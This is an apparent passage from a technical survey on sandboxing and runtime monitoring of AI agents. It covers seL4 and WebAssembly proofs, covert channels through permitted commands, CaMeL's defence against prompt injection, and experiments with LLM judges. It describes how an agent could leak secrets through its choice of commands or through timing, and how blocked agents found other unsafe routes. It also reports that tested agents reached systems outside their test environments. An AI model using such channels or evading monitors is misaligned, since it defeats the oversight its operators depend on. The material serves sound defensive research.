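- **Binary correctness.** The machine code does what the C code says, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Integrity and confidentiality depend on how the engineer configures the system. If the engineer gives the agent write access to the checker's memory, the integrity theorem does not apply. The confidentiality theorem covers only programs in separate scheduling domains, which take turns on the processor. Another proof covers a tool that sets up access rights at startup from a written description.

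Some processors lack some of the seL4 proofs. The table draws on *Verified Configurations* from the seL4 Foundation, *The seL4 verification project* from Trustworthy Systems, and the more recent *seL4 News*, which announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
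| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Intel | yes | no | no |

Each entry applies to particular boards and settings. All the proofs are for a single processor core, so they don't cover a server that runs seL4 on 32 cores.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what can still go wrong. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct, that the processor works as its formal model predicts, and that the kernel manages the caches properly. Devices that can write to memory directly, such as many network cards, must be absent or well behaved, because they could overwrite the kernel. The first confidentiality proof, presented by NICTA (2013), an Australian research institute, required engineers to disable direct memory access and device interrupts altogether. The proofs do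 not cover timing channels.

seL4's developers know of no functional defect in the verified code since 2009, but they have found defects in every kind of code that the proofs assume is correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical bug in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm that could crash the whole system. The bug also affected verified configurations, because their proofs assume that cache maintenance is correct. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited the unproved parts of the kernel and fixed more security problems, some of which Anthropic had reported.

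The effort that proofs take explains Anderson's third condition. Heiser reports that the first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, and that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as large takes about four times the work. A command checker is much smaller than a kernel. Heiser's group builds systems on seL4 from components that are mostly under 500 lines each, and its early experiments suggest that automated tools can verify such components one at a time.

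### Software isolation and WebAssembly

Isolation can also be built into the program's own machine code. In 1993, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues introduced software fault isolation in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*. Before each memory access or jump, a tool adds instructions that force the address into the program's own region. If the region is 2ᵏ bytes long and starts at a multiple of 2ᵏ, these instructions can keep the last k bits of the address and replace the rest with the region's number. A stray access can then damage only the program's own data.

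WebAssembly, a portable code format that web browsers and some servers run, has this kind of isolation built into the language. A program addresses its memory with a 32-bit index plus a fixed 32-bit offset, so it can reach at most about 8 gigabytes past the start of that memory. Many implementations reserve that whole range and make the processor stop the program if it touches an unused part. The program can affect anything outside its memory only by calling functions that the host supplies, which form its actuator interface.

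Researchers have verified different parts of this arrangement. Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, proved that the language's type system is sound and found errors in the draft specification. That proof covers the language's definition, so a faulty compiler could still produce code that escapes the sandbox. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022), in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, proved that one compiler's output stays inside the sandbox. They did not have to prove that the compiled program computes the right results. Morrisett, Tan and colleagues had earlier built *RockSalt* (2012), which checks finished machine code for 32-bit Intel processors. They proved that any program the checker accepts obeys the sandbox rule, according to a formal model of part of the instruction set.

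These proofs assume that the processor matches the model and that the host's own functions are safe. The models describe the results of instructions but leave out their timing and speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. Since 2018, researchers have shown that a processor can briefly run instructions that a bounds check should have blocked, leaving traces that timing measurements reveal.

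Most sandboxes in everyday use lack proofs this strong. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents they were testing had reached real systems outside the test environment.

### The confinement problem

Information could still leak even with a perfect kernel and a perfect checker. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs another person's program, such as a tax calculator, on private data. The program might give wrong answers, which the customer would have as evidence, or it might pass the data to the program's owner, usually without leaving any sign. Lampson's problem is to confine any program so that it cannot leak, even if some programs then stop working.

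He sorts the possible leaks into three categories:

- **Storage.** The program writes to something that another program can read later. It need not be a file's contents. If the system refuses to open a file that is already in use, then whether the file is open is itself a signal worth one bit.
- **Legitimate channels.** The program's owner has to receive a bill, and the amount on the bill can encode data.
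- **Covert channels.** The program changes something that nobody intended as a means of communication. For example, it can alternate between heavy and light computation, and another program can observe the computer slowing down and speeding up.

Later writers also use "covert channel" for many of the leaks in the first category.

Noise doesn't close a covert channel. Lampson points out that a suitable code gets the message through reliably as long as the program has any effect at all on what the receiver observes. Claude Shannon's information theory gives the rate. If the receiver misreads each one-bit signal with probability p, the channel carries

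1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per signal. With p = 0.4, the receiver is wrong almost half the time and the result is about 0.029 bits. One signal a second still adds up to about 314 bytes a day.

Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the program calls no other program. He considers it impractical because even routine operating system services, such as sharing the processor, can leak information. He also proposes "masking", in which the customer determines everything that goes into a channel. For example, a bill carries no information if the customer fixes the amount in advance. To mask system load, the operating system would have to slow the program down or add unnecessary disk activity until its behaviour matched a pattern set by the customer. This may be inefficient, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer to limit how much information the channel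 can carry.

More than 50 years later, timing is still the difficult part. By design, instruction sets don't specify how long an instruction takes, so a proof based on one cannot rule out timing leaks. Researchers have designed a mechanism for seL4 called time protection, but *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) still listed formal verification of its newest parts among the next steps.

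### How much a permitted command can carry

An agent that can choose between commands can send information through its choices, even without a covert channel. Suppose a checker passes on one command a second, on a fixed clock, from a list of 16 that includes "do nothing". Each command carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the agent can send 345,600 bits, or 43,200 bytes, a day to anyone who can observe the commands.

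Whether this is a lot depends on the size of the secret. At 4 bits a second, a 128-bit encryption key leaks in 32 seconds, while a one-terabyte file, roughly the size of a large language model's weights, takes about 63,000 years. At one command an hour, the rate falls to 12 bytes a day, but the key still leaks in 32 hours.

This calculation depends on the fixed clock. If the agent could send a single command at any second of the day, the timing alone would carry log₂ 86,400, or about 16 bits. Free text can carry far more. An email of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 64 can carry 6,000 bits, as much as 25 minutes of choosing one of the 16 commands every second.

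The payments cap happens to limit this flow too. If order counts, there are 2ˢ⁻¹ ways to pay Anna a total of s in whole, positive amounts. Adding these up for every total from 1 to 100, plus the case of no payment, gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the amounts can carry at most 100 bits over the assistant's lifetime. This holds only if the checker refuses transfers of 0, which the agent could otherwise send forever without changing the total. The limit also doesn't count information carried by the timing of the transfers.

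If an agent encodes a secret in its choice of allowed commands, a checker cannot find the code by inspecting the log, because every command in it is allowed. Whether the choices depend on a secret is a fact about all the agent's possible runs, so a rule against such dependence is a hyperproperty. A designer also cannot reduce the channel's capacity to zero and keep the agent useful. An agent that makes any decision for its user has at least two possible outputs, and anyone who observes which one occurs learns something. A designer can still keep secrets out of the sandbox, limit the channel's rate, and restrict who can observe the commands. This restriction includes engineers, because secrets can also leak through a log that they read.

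### Commands that carry programs

Checking transfer(to, amount) is easy because the command does only what its two values describe. If the agent also has a command run(script), which runs a script on a computer outside the sandbox, it can send the program P from the halting reduction. P simulates a machine M and transfers 101 to Anna if M halts. The command is short and correctly formed, but no checker can decide for every such script whether it will ever make the forbidden transfer, because that would solve the halting problem.

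Many commands can carry programs without being labelled as programs. A spreadsheet may contain macros, and a change to a software project will run on other people's computers. An email is plain data to the mail server, but another language model with tools may follow its text as instructions. The agent can also deliver a program one harmless-looking line at a time, if something outside later runs the assembled file.

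Anderson's panel faced this problem in 1972 and judged that existing computers could safely serve users with different clearances if those users could only send queries or fixed transactions, but not if they could write programs. An engineer can do the same today by giving the agent a `transfer` command but no `run` command. If the agent has to send programs, the engineer can restrict the language, as Cedar and eBPF do, or require a safety proof with each program.

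Another solution is Lampson's transitivity rule, which requires that if a confined program calls a program the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. For run(script), the outside computer would need its own sandbox, in which the script could move money only through the same checker, with the same totals. The checker would then block P's transfer to Anna. This works only if the engineer controls the computer that receives the script, which is rare for an email attachment.

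### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, applies a similar idea to the agent's own plan. It protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is a program that carries out code line by line:

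1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the plan. Whenever the plan needs a value from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the second model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their records.
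4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a set of rules. It may then run the call, refuse it or ask the user.

Suppose the user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting", and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes might make the second model return a different address. The attacker cannot add a step to the plan, because the first model never reads the notes. The interpreter also tracks where the address came from and checks whether the owner of that address has permission to read the document. In this case the address came from the notes and its owner has no permission, so the interpreter does not send the email automatically.

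CaMeL's interpreter checks each call as it happens, so it doesn't have to predict what the code it runs will do, which is undecidable in general. These checks don't cover a script or attachment that is sent out through a permitted call and runs elsewhere.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. It used nearly three times as many tokens for both input and output. Some tasks fail because the first model has to write the plan without access to the data. For instance, if the user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the tools needed depend on an email that the first model can't read. Someone also has to write the rules for each tool, and if these trigger too many approval requests, users may start approving calls without reading them.

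Some information can still leak. If a plan contacts an outside website once for each item in a private list, the website's owner learns the number of items, even though no request contains any private data. CaMeL has a strict mode that treats everything inside a loop or a condition as dependent on the values that control it. This mode closes some of these leaks but doesn't remove timing channels, and it also blocks more calls that are harmless.

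Debenedetti and colleagues also exclude attacks that change neither the plan nor the flow of data. For example, if the user asks only for a summary of an email, a planted sentence could make the second model write a false summary without any step breaking the rules.

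## Why permitted commands can still cause harm

A sandbox that works perfectly can still let a false summary reach a user. The rest of this section covers cases where the sandbox has no leaks, the checker has no bugs, and every command it passes obeys the rule. Even then, the rule may depend on wrong figures about the physical world, or on a term such as "private data" that takes judgement to apply. Commands that are harmless one at a time may also do harm together.

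### A stopping distance that is 10 metres too short

A car that travels at speed v and slows down at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 5 m/s², that distance is 400/10 = 40 metres. A shield computed from this figure would let a car moving at 20 m/s drive on until an obstacle is 40 metres away, and then force full braking.

On a wet road, the same brakes may slow the car at only 4 m/s². The car then needs 400/8 = 50 metres to stop, 10 metres more than it has. At the obstacle, v² is still 400 − 2 × 4 × 40 = 80, so the car hits it at almost 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. Every command obeyed the rule, and the algorithm computed the shield correctly from its model, but that model did not include wet roads.

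A shield that assumes braking of 4 m/s² would prevent this crash, but it would also make the car brake 10 metres earlier on dry roads. On ice, where the brakes might provide 1 m/s², the car needs 200 metres to stop. A single fixed limit that covered every road would make the car very slow.

The formula also ignores the time between decisions. If the shield checks the car every tenth of a second, a car at a steady 20 m/s covers 2 metres before the next check, so even on a dry road the limit has to be 42 metres. If the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, it covers 2.01 metres, reaches 20.2 m/s and then needs another 40.8 metres to stop, so the limit rises to about 42.8 metres. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) describes rules of this kind, in which a goal such as "stay at least one foot away from other cars" becomes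 a minimum distance that depends on speed.

### Finite models of continuous motion

Engineers often describe a car or a tank as a hybrid automaton, a finite-state machine combined with quantities that change continuously, such as speed or water level. Each state has its own law for how these quantities change. In one example from *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998), a tank's level rises by 1 to 3 cm per second in one valve position and falls by 2 to 4 cm per second in the other.

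No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can reach a given unsafe state. An algorithm does exist for a simple class in which each quantity changes at a rate between fixed bounds, as in the tank, and two restrictions hold:

- The automaton never compares two quantities whose rates have different bounds.
- Whenever the bounds on a quantity's rate change, the quantity starts again from a newly assigned value.

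Under these restrictions the problem is in PSPACE. Dropping either restriction makes it undecidable, because the automaton can then simulate a machine with two counters. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in the conference version, had already shown that the problem is undecidable even for machines whose only continuous quantities are ordinary clocks and a single stopwatch, a clock that the machine can pause.

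The second restriction excludes the tank, because turning the valve does not make a real water level jump to a new value. Like Rice's theorem, the result rules out any single algorithm that works for the whole class, but it doesn't make this particular tank hard to analyse.

The algorithm that computes a shield needs a finite list of states, so a designer has to replace the continuous system with a finite abstraction. For the tank, the designer might divide the level into intervals of 1 cm and let the shield act once a second. With the valve in the first position, a level between 10 and 11 cm will be between 11 and 14 cm one second later, so the finite model lists three possible next intervals. If the list includes everything the real tank can do, the shield's guarantee also holds for the real tank. If the pump sometimes adds 3.5 cm in a second, the level can reach 14.5 cm, and the shield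 doesn't guard against this because the model doesn't include it.

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, point out that designers rarely have a complete and accurate model. Their alternative is to learn one from the agent's own experience:

1. The agent explores with a shield that blocks nothing, and the software records its actions and the safety-relevant observations.
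2. A learning algorithm arranges these records as a tree and merges branches whose continuations are statistically similar. The result is a Markov decision process with estimated probabilities.
3. A second algorithm computes a shield from this model, and the agent explores again with the new shield.

Each round adds data and improves the shield. In tests on slippery grid worlds, the later shields prevented many violations. The method can't prevent every violation, because the agent starts without protection and the learned model may omit dangers the agent has never encountered.

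### Checking the model while the system runs

A designer can also keep testing the model after the system starts. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) begins with a proof that a hybrid model never breaks the safety rule. At runtime, monitors check whether the real system behaves like the model by testing, at each step, whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. A theorem prover reduces this test to simple arithmetic before the system starts, so the monitor only has to insert numbers.

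Their main example is a tank with a maximum content of m litres. A controller chooses a flow f, in litres per second, at least once every ε seconds, and a negative flow drains the tank. If the tank held x litres at the last measurement and holds x⁺ litres t seconds later, the monitor checks that

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f · t, and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε,

and that neither x nor x⁺ is negative. The upper limit on f prevents an overflow before the next decision, since a flow of (m − x)/ε adds at most m − x litres in ε seconds.

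ModelPlex derives three monitors from such a model. Take m = 100 and ε = 1:

- The controller monitor checks the proposed command. With 99.5 litres in the tank, the limit is 0.5 litres per second, so it rejects a flow of 0.8 and substitutes a command already proved safe.
- The prediction monitor allows for small errors in the model. Suppose the pump may deliver up to 0.1 more than the controller requests. A flow of 0.45 passes the first check, but it could bring the tank to 99.5 + 0.55 = 100.05 litres, so this monitor rejects it.
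- The model monitor compares the result with the prediction. If the tank held 90 litres and the flow was 0.4, it should hold 90.4 litres a second later. If the gauge shows 91, the proof no longer applies and a fail-safe action takes over. In practice, the monitor has to tolerate small differences, because the model leaves out details such as the effect of the water level on the flow.

The controller monitor and the prediction monitor act before a command takes effect, but the model monitor can only detect a deviation afterwards. In the braking example, the model predicts a speed of 17.5 m/s after half a second of full braking, but the car on the wet road is still moving at 18 m/s. A model monitor would detect the difference, but by then the car has 30.5 metres left and needs 40.5 metres to stop. If the system had detected the wet road 60 metres before the obstacle, the car could have stopped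 with 10 metres to spare.

The later paper by Mitsch and Platzer therefore builds known errors into the monitors from the start. It treats wheel slip as a difference between the command and its effect. If the controller requests a deceleration of 5 m/s² and slip can reduce it by up to 1 m/s², the monitor has to use 4 m/s² in its calculation, which gives the correct stopping distance of 50 metres. However, often no sensor measures the quantities that determine whether a model is accurate. A car has no sensor for road grip, for example, so the monitor has to infer it from how the speed changes over time.

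As Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge, no guarantee is possible without a known limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. The monitors will still detect a deviation at the next measurement and start the fail-safe action as early as they can, but that action may come too late.

### Handing over to a simple controller

ModelPlex needs something safe to switch to, and for this it uses an older arrangement, the Simplex architecture. Simplex combines a complex, unverifiable controller with a simple, verified one. Crenshaw (2008) traces its best-known description to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and describes it as a way to keep the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

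Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose we have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify, and a slow one, Bubble Sort, with a proof of correctness:

1. The fast program may rearrange the items in the list, but a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any.
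2. If it finishes in time, the same component reads through the result once to check that the items are in order.
3. If the result is wrong or late, Bubble Sort does the job.

The output is always correct, whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that a human could take its place.

Sorting is a convenient case because an answer is much easier to check than to find. But often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex then makes an easier check, whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command. If it might not, Simplex rejects the command by default. Otherwise, Simplex allows the command, even if it is a poor choice.

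Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software is sophisticated and performs well in a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal software is flying the aircraft, it should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the old laws can handle.

The engineer still has to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the design is supposed to tolerate. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex monitors as similar to those in Simplex, except that they come with a proof of correctness and check the whole model, including the physics, as well as the commands. *RSimplex*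 (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) brings Simplex closer to ModelPlex by adding a monitor that estimates how uncertain the system's behaviour has become and can also trigger the switch. This version handles some physical failures as well as software faults.

### When there is no safe fallback

A fallback works only if the system can still recover. Mitsch and Platzer prove two versions of this. If the system is in a provably safe state and the monitor replaces a bad command before it reaches the motors or brakes, the command does no damage. If the physical world stops matching the model, the guarantee holds only if the fallback acts at the moment the mismatch begins, but a monitor that relies on measurements usually detects it later.

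The car 40 metres from an obstacle on a wet road has no fallback, because it is already braking fully and no available command is safer. A verified second controller would use the same brakes on the same road, so it would not help.

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be another way of flying. In an example from the same paper, a pilot can avoid another aircraft by entering a circular holding pattern. A formula determines from the positions, directions and speeds whether circling is safe, and the pilot has to start circling while the formula still permits it. The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, so the proof does not cover what happens if that aircraft turns.

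Software agents often have an easier fallback, which is to do nothing. Blocking a transfer, for example, leaves the money where it is. But doing nothing can also cause harm. If an insurance policy lapses unless the assistant pays the premium today, and the monitor can't confirm the recipient's account number, both paying and not paying may hurt the user. Fallbacks also can't undo what someone has learned from an email the assistant already sent.

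### Rules that need a judge

Unlike the stopping distance, the rule against emailing private data to outsiders has no exact formula, and the language model that checks each email can miss a violation or block a harmless message.

Small error rates add up over a long run. If a judge misses each violation with probability β, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in H violations is

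1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

With β = 1% and H = 100, this is about 63%, the same as for the tank's 100 risky openings. The figure assumes that all 100 steps are violations, as they might be if an attacker keeps trying. If only one step in ten is a violation, the chance falls to about 10%. To keep the risk at 5% over 100 violations, the judge can miss no more than about one in 2,000.

Real errors are rarely independent, because an attacker who finds one email that gets through can send similar ones. The total risk is at most H × β, however the errors are related. For 100 violations, this bound is an unhelpful 100% when β is 1%, but 5% when β is 0.05%.

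A stricter judge misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless actions. In Ray's experiments, each judge gives an action a risk score, and the monitor blocks every action at or above a threshold. To choose the threshold, Ray collects n known violations and sorts them by score. If the judge is allowed to miss a share τ of violations, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is (n + 1)τ rounded down. If k is zero, the monitor blocks everything.

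This method guarantees the miss rate on average if future violations resemble the collected ones, but it needs many examples. With 17 violations and τ = 5%, the position is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. A threshold that lets anything through needs at least 19 examples. For a total risk of 5% over 100 steps, τ must be 0.05%, which raises the minimum to 1,999.

Ray applied the method to 23 judges, using 97 harmless instructions and 35 malicious ones from the AgentDojo benchmark. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything, because half of the malicious instructions were needed for testing and too few remained. With a target of 10%, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

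A judge also needs information about where an instruction came from. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and text. In one case of each pair the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from an untrusted source such as a web page. A judge that considers only the call cannot do better than chance (50%). When the judges were also given the instruction's source, a model with 0.5 billion parameters still scored 50%, one with 3 billion scored 56%, and one with 7 billion scored 97%. Ray also found that adding misleading text to a judge's input can make many judges miss more violations.

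### How agents respond to a blocked call

Scores on a fixed set of examples do not show what happens when a judge works inside a running agent. Ray's 949-episode experiment tested two judges in that setting. The agent, a small model with 7 billion parameters, worked on AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions.

| Judge | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
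| 7 billion parameters, high threshold | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, lower threshold | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks because its lower threshold made it block most calls. The two judges differ in both size and threshold, so the results don't show which size is better. For the larger judge, the drop from 45 to 30 attacks could be due to chance.

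The judge's drawbacks were greatest where it had nothing to prevent. In the 560 episodes with office tools such as email and calendars, no attack succeeded even without a judge. The smaller judge still blocked 85% of the calls in these episodes, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

When a call is blocked, the agent may give up, correct the call or try another route, which may be worse. Ray repeated the 389 episodes from the other three areas and compared each one with and without a judge. For the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was absent and 5 succeeded only when it was present. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22.

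The numbers alone don't prove that blocking can redirect an agent into a different attack, though Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a judge as proof of this. Some outcomes differ between runs even without a judge. The same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the first run without one and 38 in the second.

The theoretical argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Ray compares two systems that behave identically when nothing blocks them and have equally accurate judges. When the first step is blocked, one system stops and the other proposes a new violation. Recordings of unblocked runs look the same for both, so no analysis of them can predict how much blocking each system will need to stay safe.

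A second example shows that a monitor should remember what it has blocked. An agent makes a proposal and, if the monitor blocks it, makes one more. The second proposal always gets a low risk score of 0.2, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first proposal had a high score and only 2% of the time if the first had a low score. Suppose the chance of a violation getting through must be at most 5%. The best monitor that remembers the first step blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for the best monitor that uses only the current score and step.

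Dantas and colleagues report a more drastic result from one study on τ-bench. Monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely because they found other unsafe routes. The survey gives its lowest certainty rating to most of its main findings, which rest on one or two studies each. In similar tests, Agent-C and FORGE increased the number of completed tasks, so blocking unsafe actions doesn't necessarily reduce task completion.

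### Harm from several permitted actions

A sequence of actions can do harm even if a perfect judge would approve each one. Suppose the assistant tells Ben on Monday that the user will be abroad next week. On Thursday it sends him the user's home address so that he can return a book. Each message is harmless alone, but from the two together Ben knows where the user lives and when the house will be empty.

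A monitor without memory, like a set of Cedar rules, checks each message separately, so it cannot prevent Ben from being sent both facts in separate messages. One bit of memory for each fact is enough to prevent this, because "never send Ben both facts" is a safety property that a tiny finite-state machine can enforce.

Thinking of the dangerous combination in advance is harder. Fifty separate facts about the user form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Most are harmless, and whether one is dangerous may depend on something that never appears in the trace, such as what Ben already knows.

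The same problem arises when several agents share a task. If two payments assistants each have their own monitor with a cap of 100, Anna can receive 200 even though both monitors work correctly, because neither has the other's total. An engineer can send both assistants' payments through a shared monitor with one set of totals. If that's impossible, caps of 50 each will keep the sum within 100, but they will also block a single payment of 60 when the other assistant has paid nothing.

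A shared checker requires someone with authority over all the agents. Suppose a thousand customers of a small bank have assistants that may each withdraw up to 100 a day. A rumour about the bank leads all the assistants to withdraw the full amount on the same morning, and the bank runs out of cash. Each assistant obeyed its rule and may have served its user well. Preventing the harm would have required a rule covering all thousand traces together, which no single customer could have enforced.

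Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of existing monitors for language-model agents cover only single steps or short sequences, and they rank enforcing safety across whole plans among the most important open problems. Some of the rule systems described earlier track previous calls, but they can only enforce the combinations an author has written down.

### The dispute over proofs about the world

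Whether anyone could prove that an AI system will have no harmful effects in the world is a matter of dispute. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a research programme to produce quantitative guarantees of this kind. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
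- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check

For the car, the world model might include the assumption that full braking always produces a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², and the specification might require that the car never hit an obstacle. The proof would then show that 50 metres is enough to stop from 20 m/s. Ray counts today's runtime monitors for language-model agents as examples of the same programme, although their developers mostly report measured violation rates instead of proofs.

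In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that we should not expect formal verification to give strong guarantees about the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology do not supply a complete set of symbolic rules for a proof to start from. Even if they did, nobody could measure a real situation's starting conditions completely and precisely enough. He adds that the threats people most want to exclude are especially hard to model, and he doubts that AI will improve such models soon enough to help.

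Nora Ammann, one of the framework's co-authors, answered this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues in part that a cautious model of a limited domain can be enough for a useful guarantee, because it only has to cover what matters for safety in that domain, not the whole world.

Both sides accept that a proof about a model covers the real system only if the model fits it. They disagree about how often people can build a model that fits well enough. The braking example partly supports both sides. Engineers can measure how well cars brake on wet roads and set a cautious limit, and the car can monitor whether that limit holds and slow down when conditions get worse. But the road may still be worse than the limit allows, and the car may detect this too late.

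The case for a proof is much weaker when the harm passes through people's decisions. A proof about a car can use a lower limit on its deceleration, but no one has a comparably reliable upper limit on how strongly an email can affect its reader. The effect may appear months later, when a monitor can no longer respond, and the sender cannot take the email back. Writing the specification is also hard. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language, and only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning.

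A developer can avoid part of this difficulty by proving a narrower property. To guarantee that the assistant will email only Ben, the developer needs a correct checker and a mail system that delivers to the given address, but not a model of what Ben will do after reading the message.
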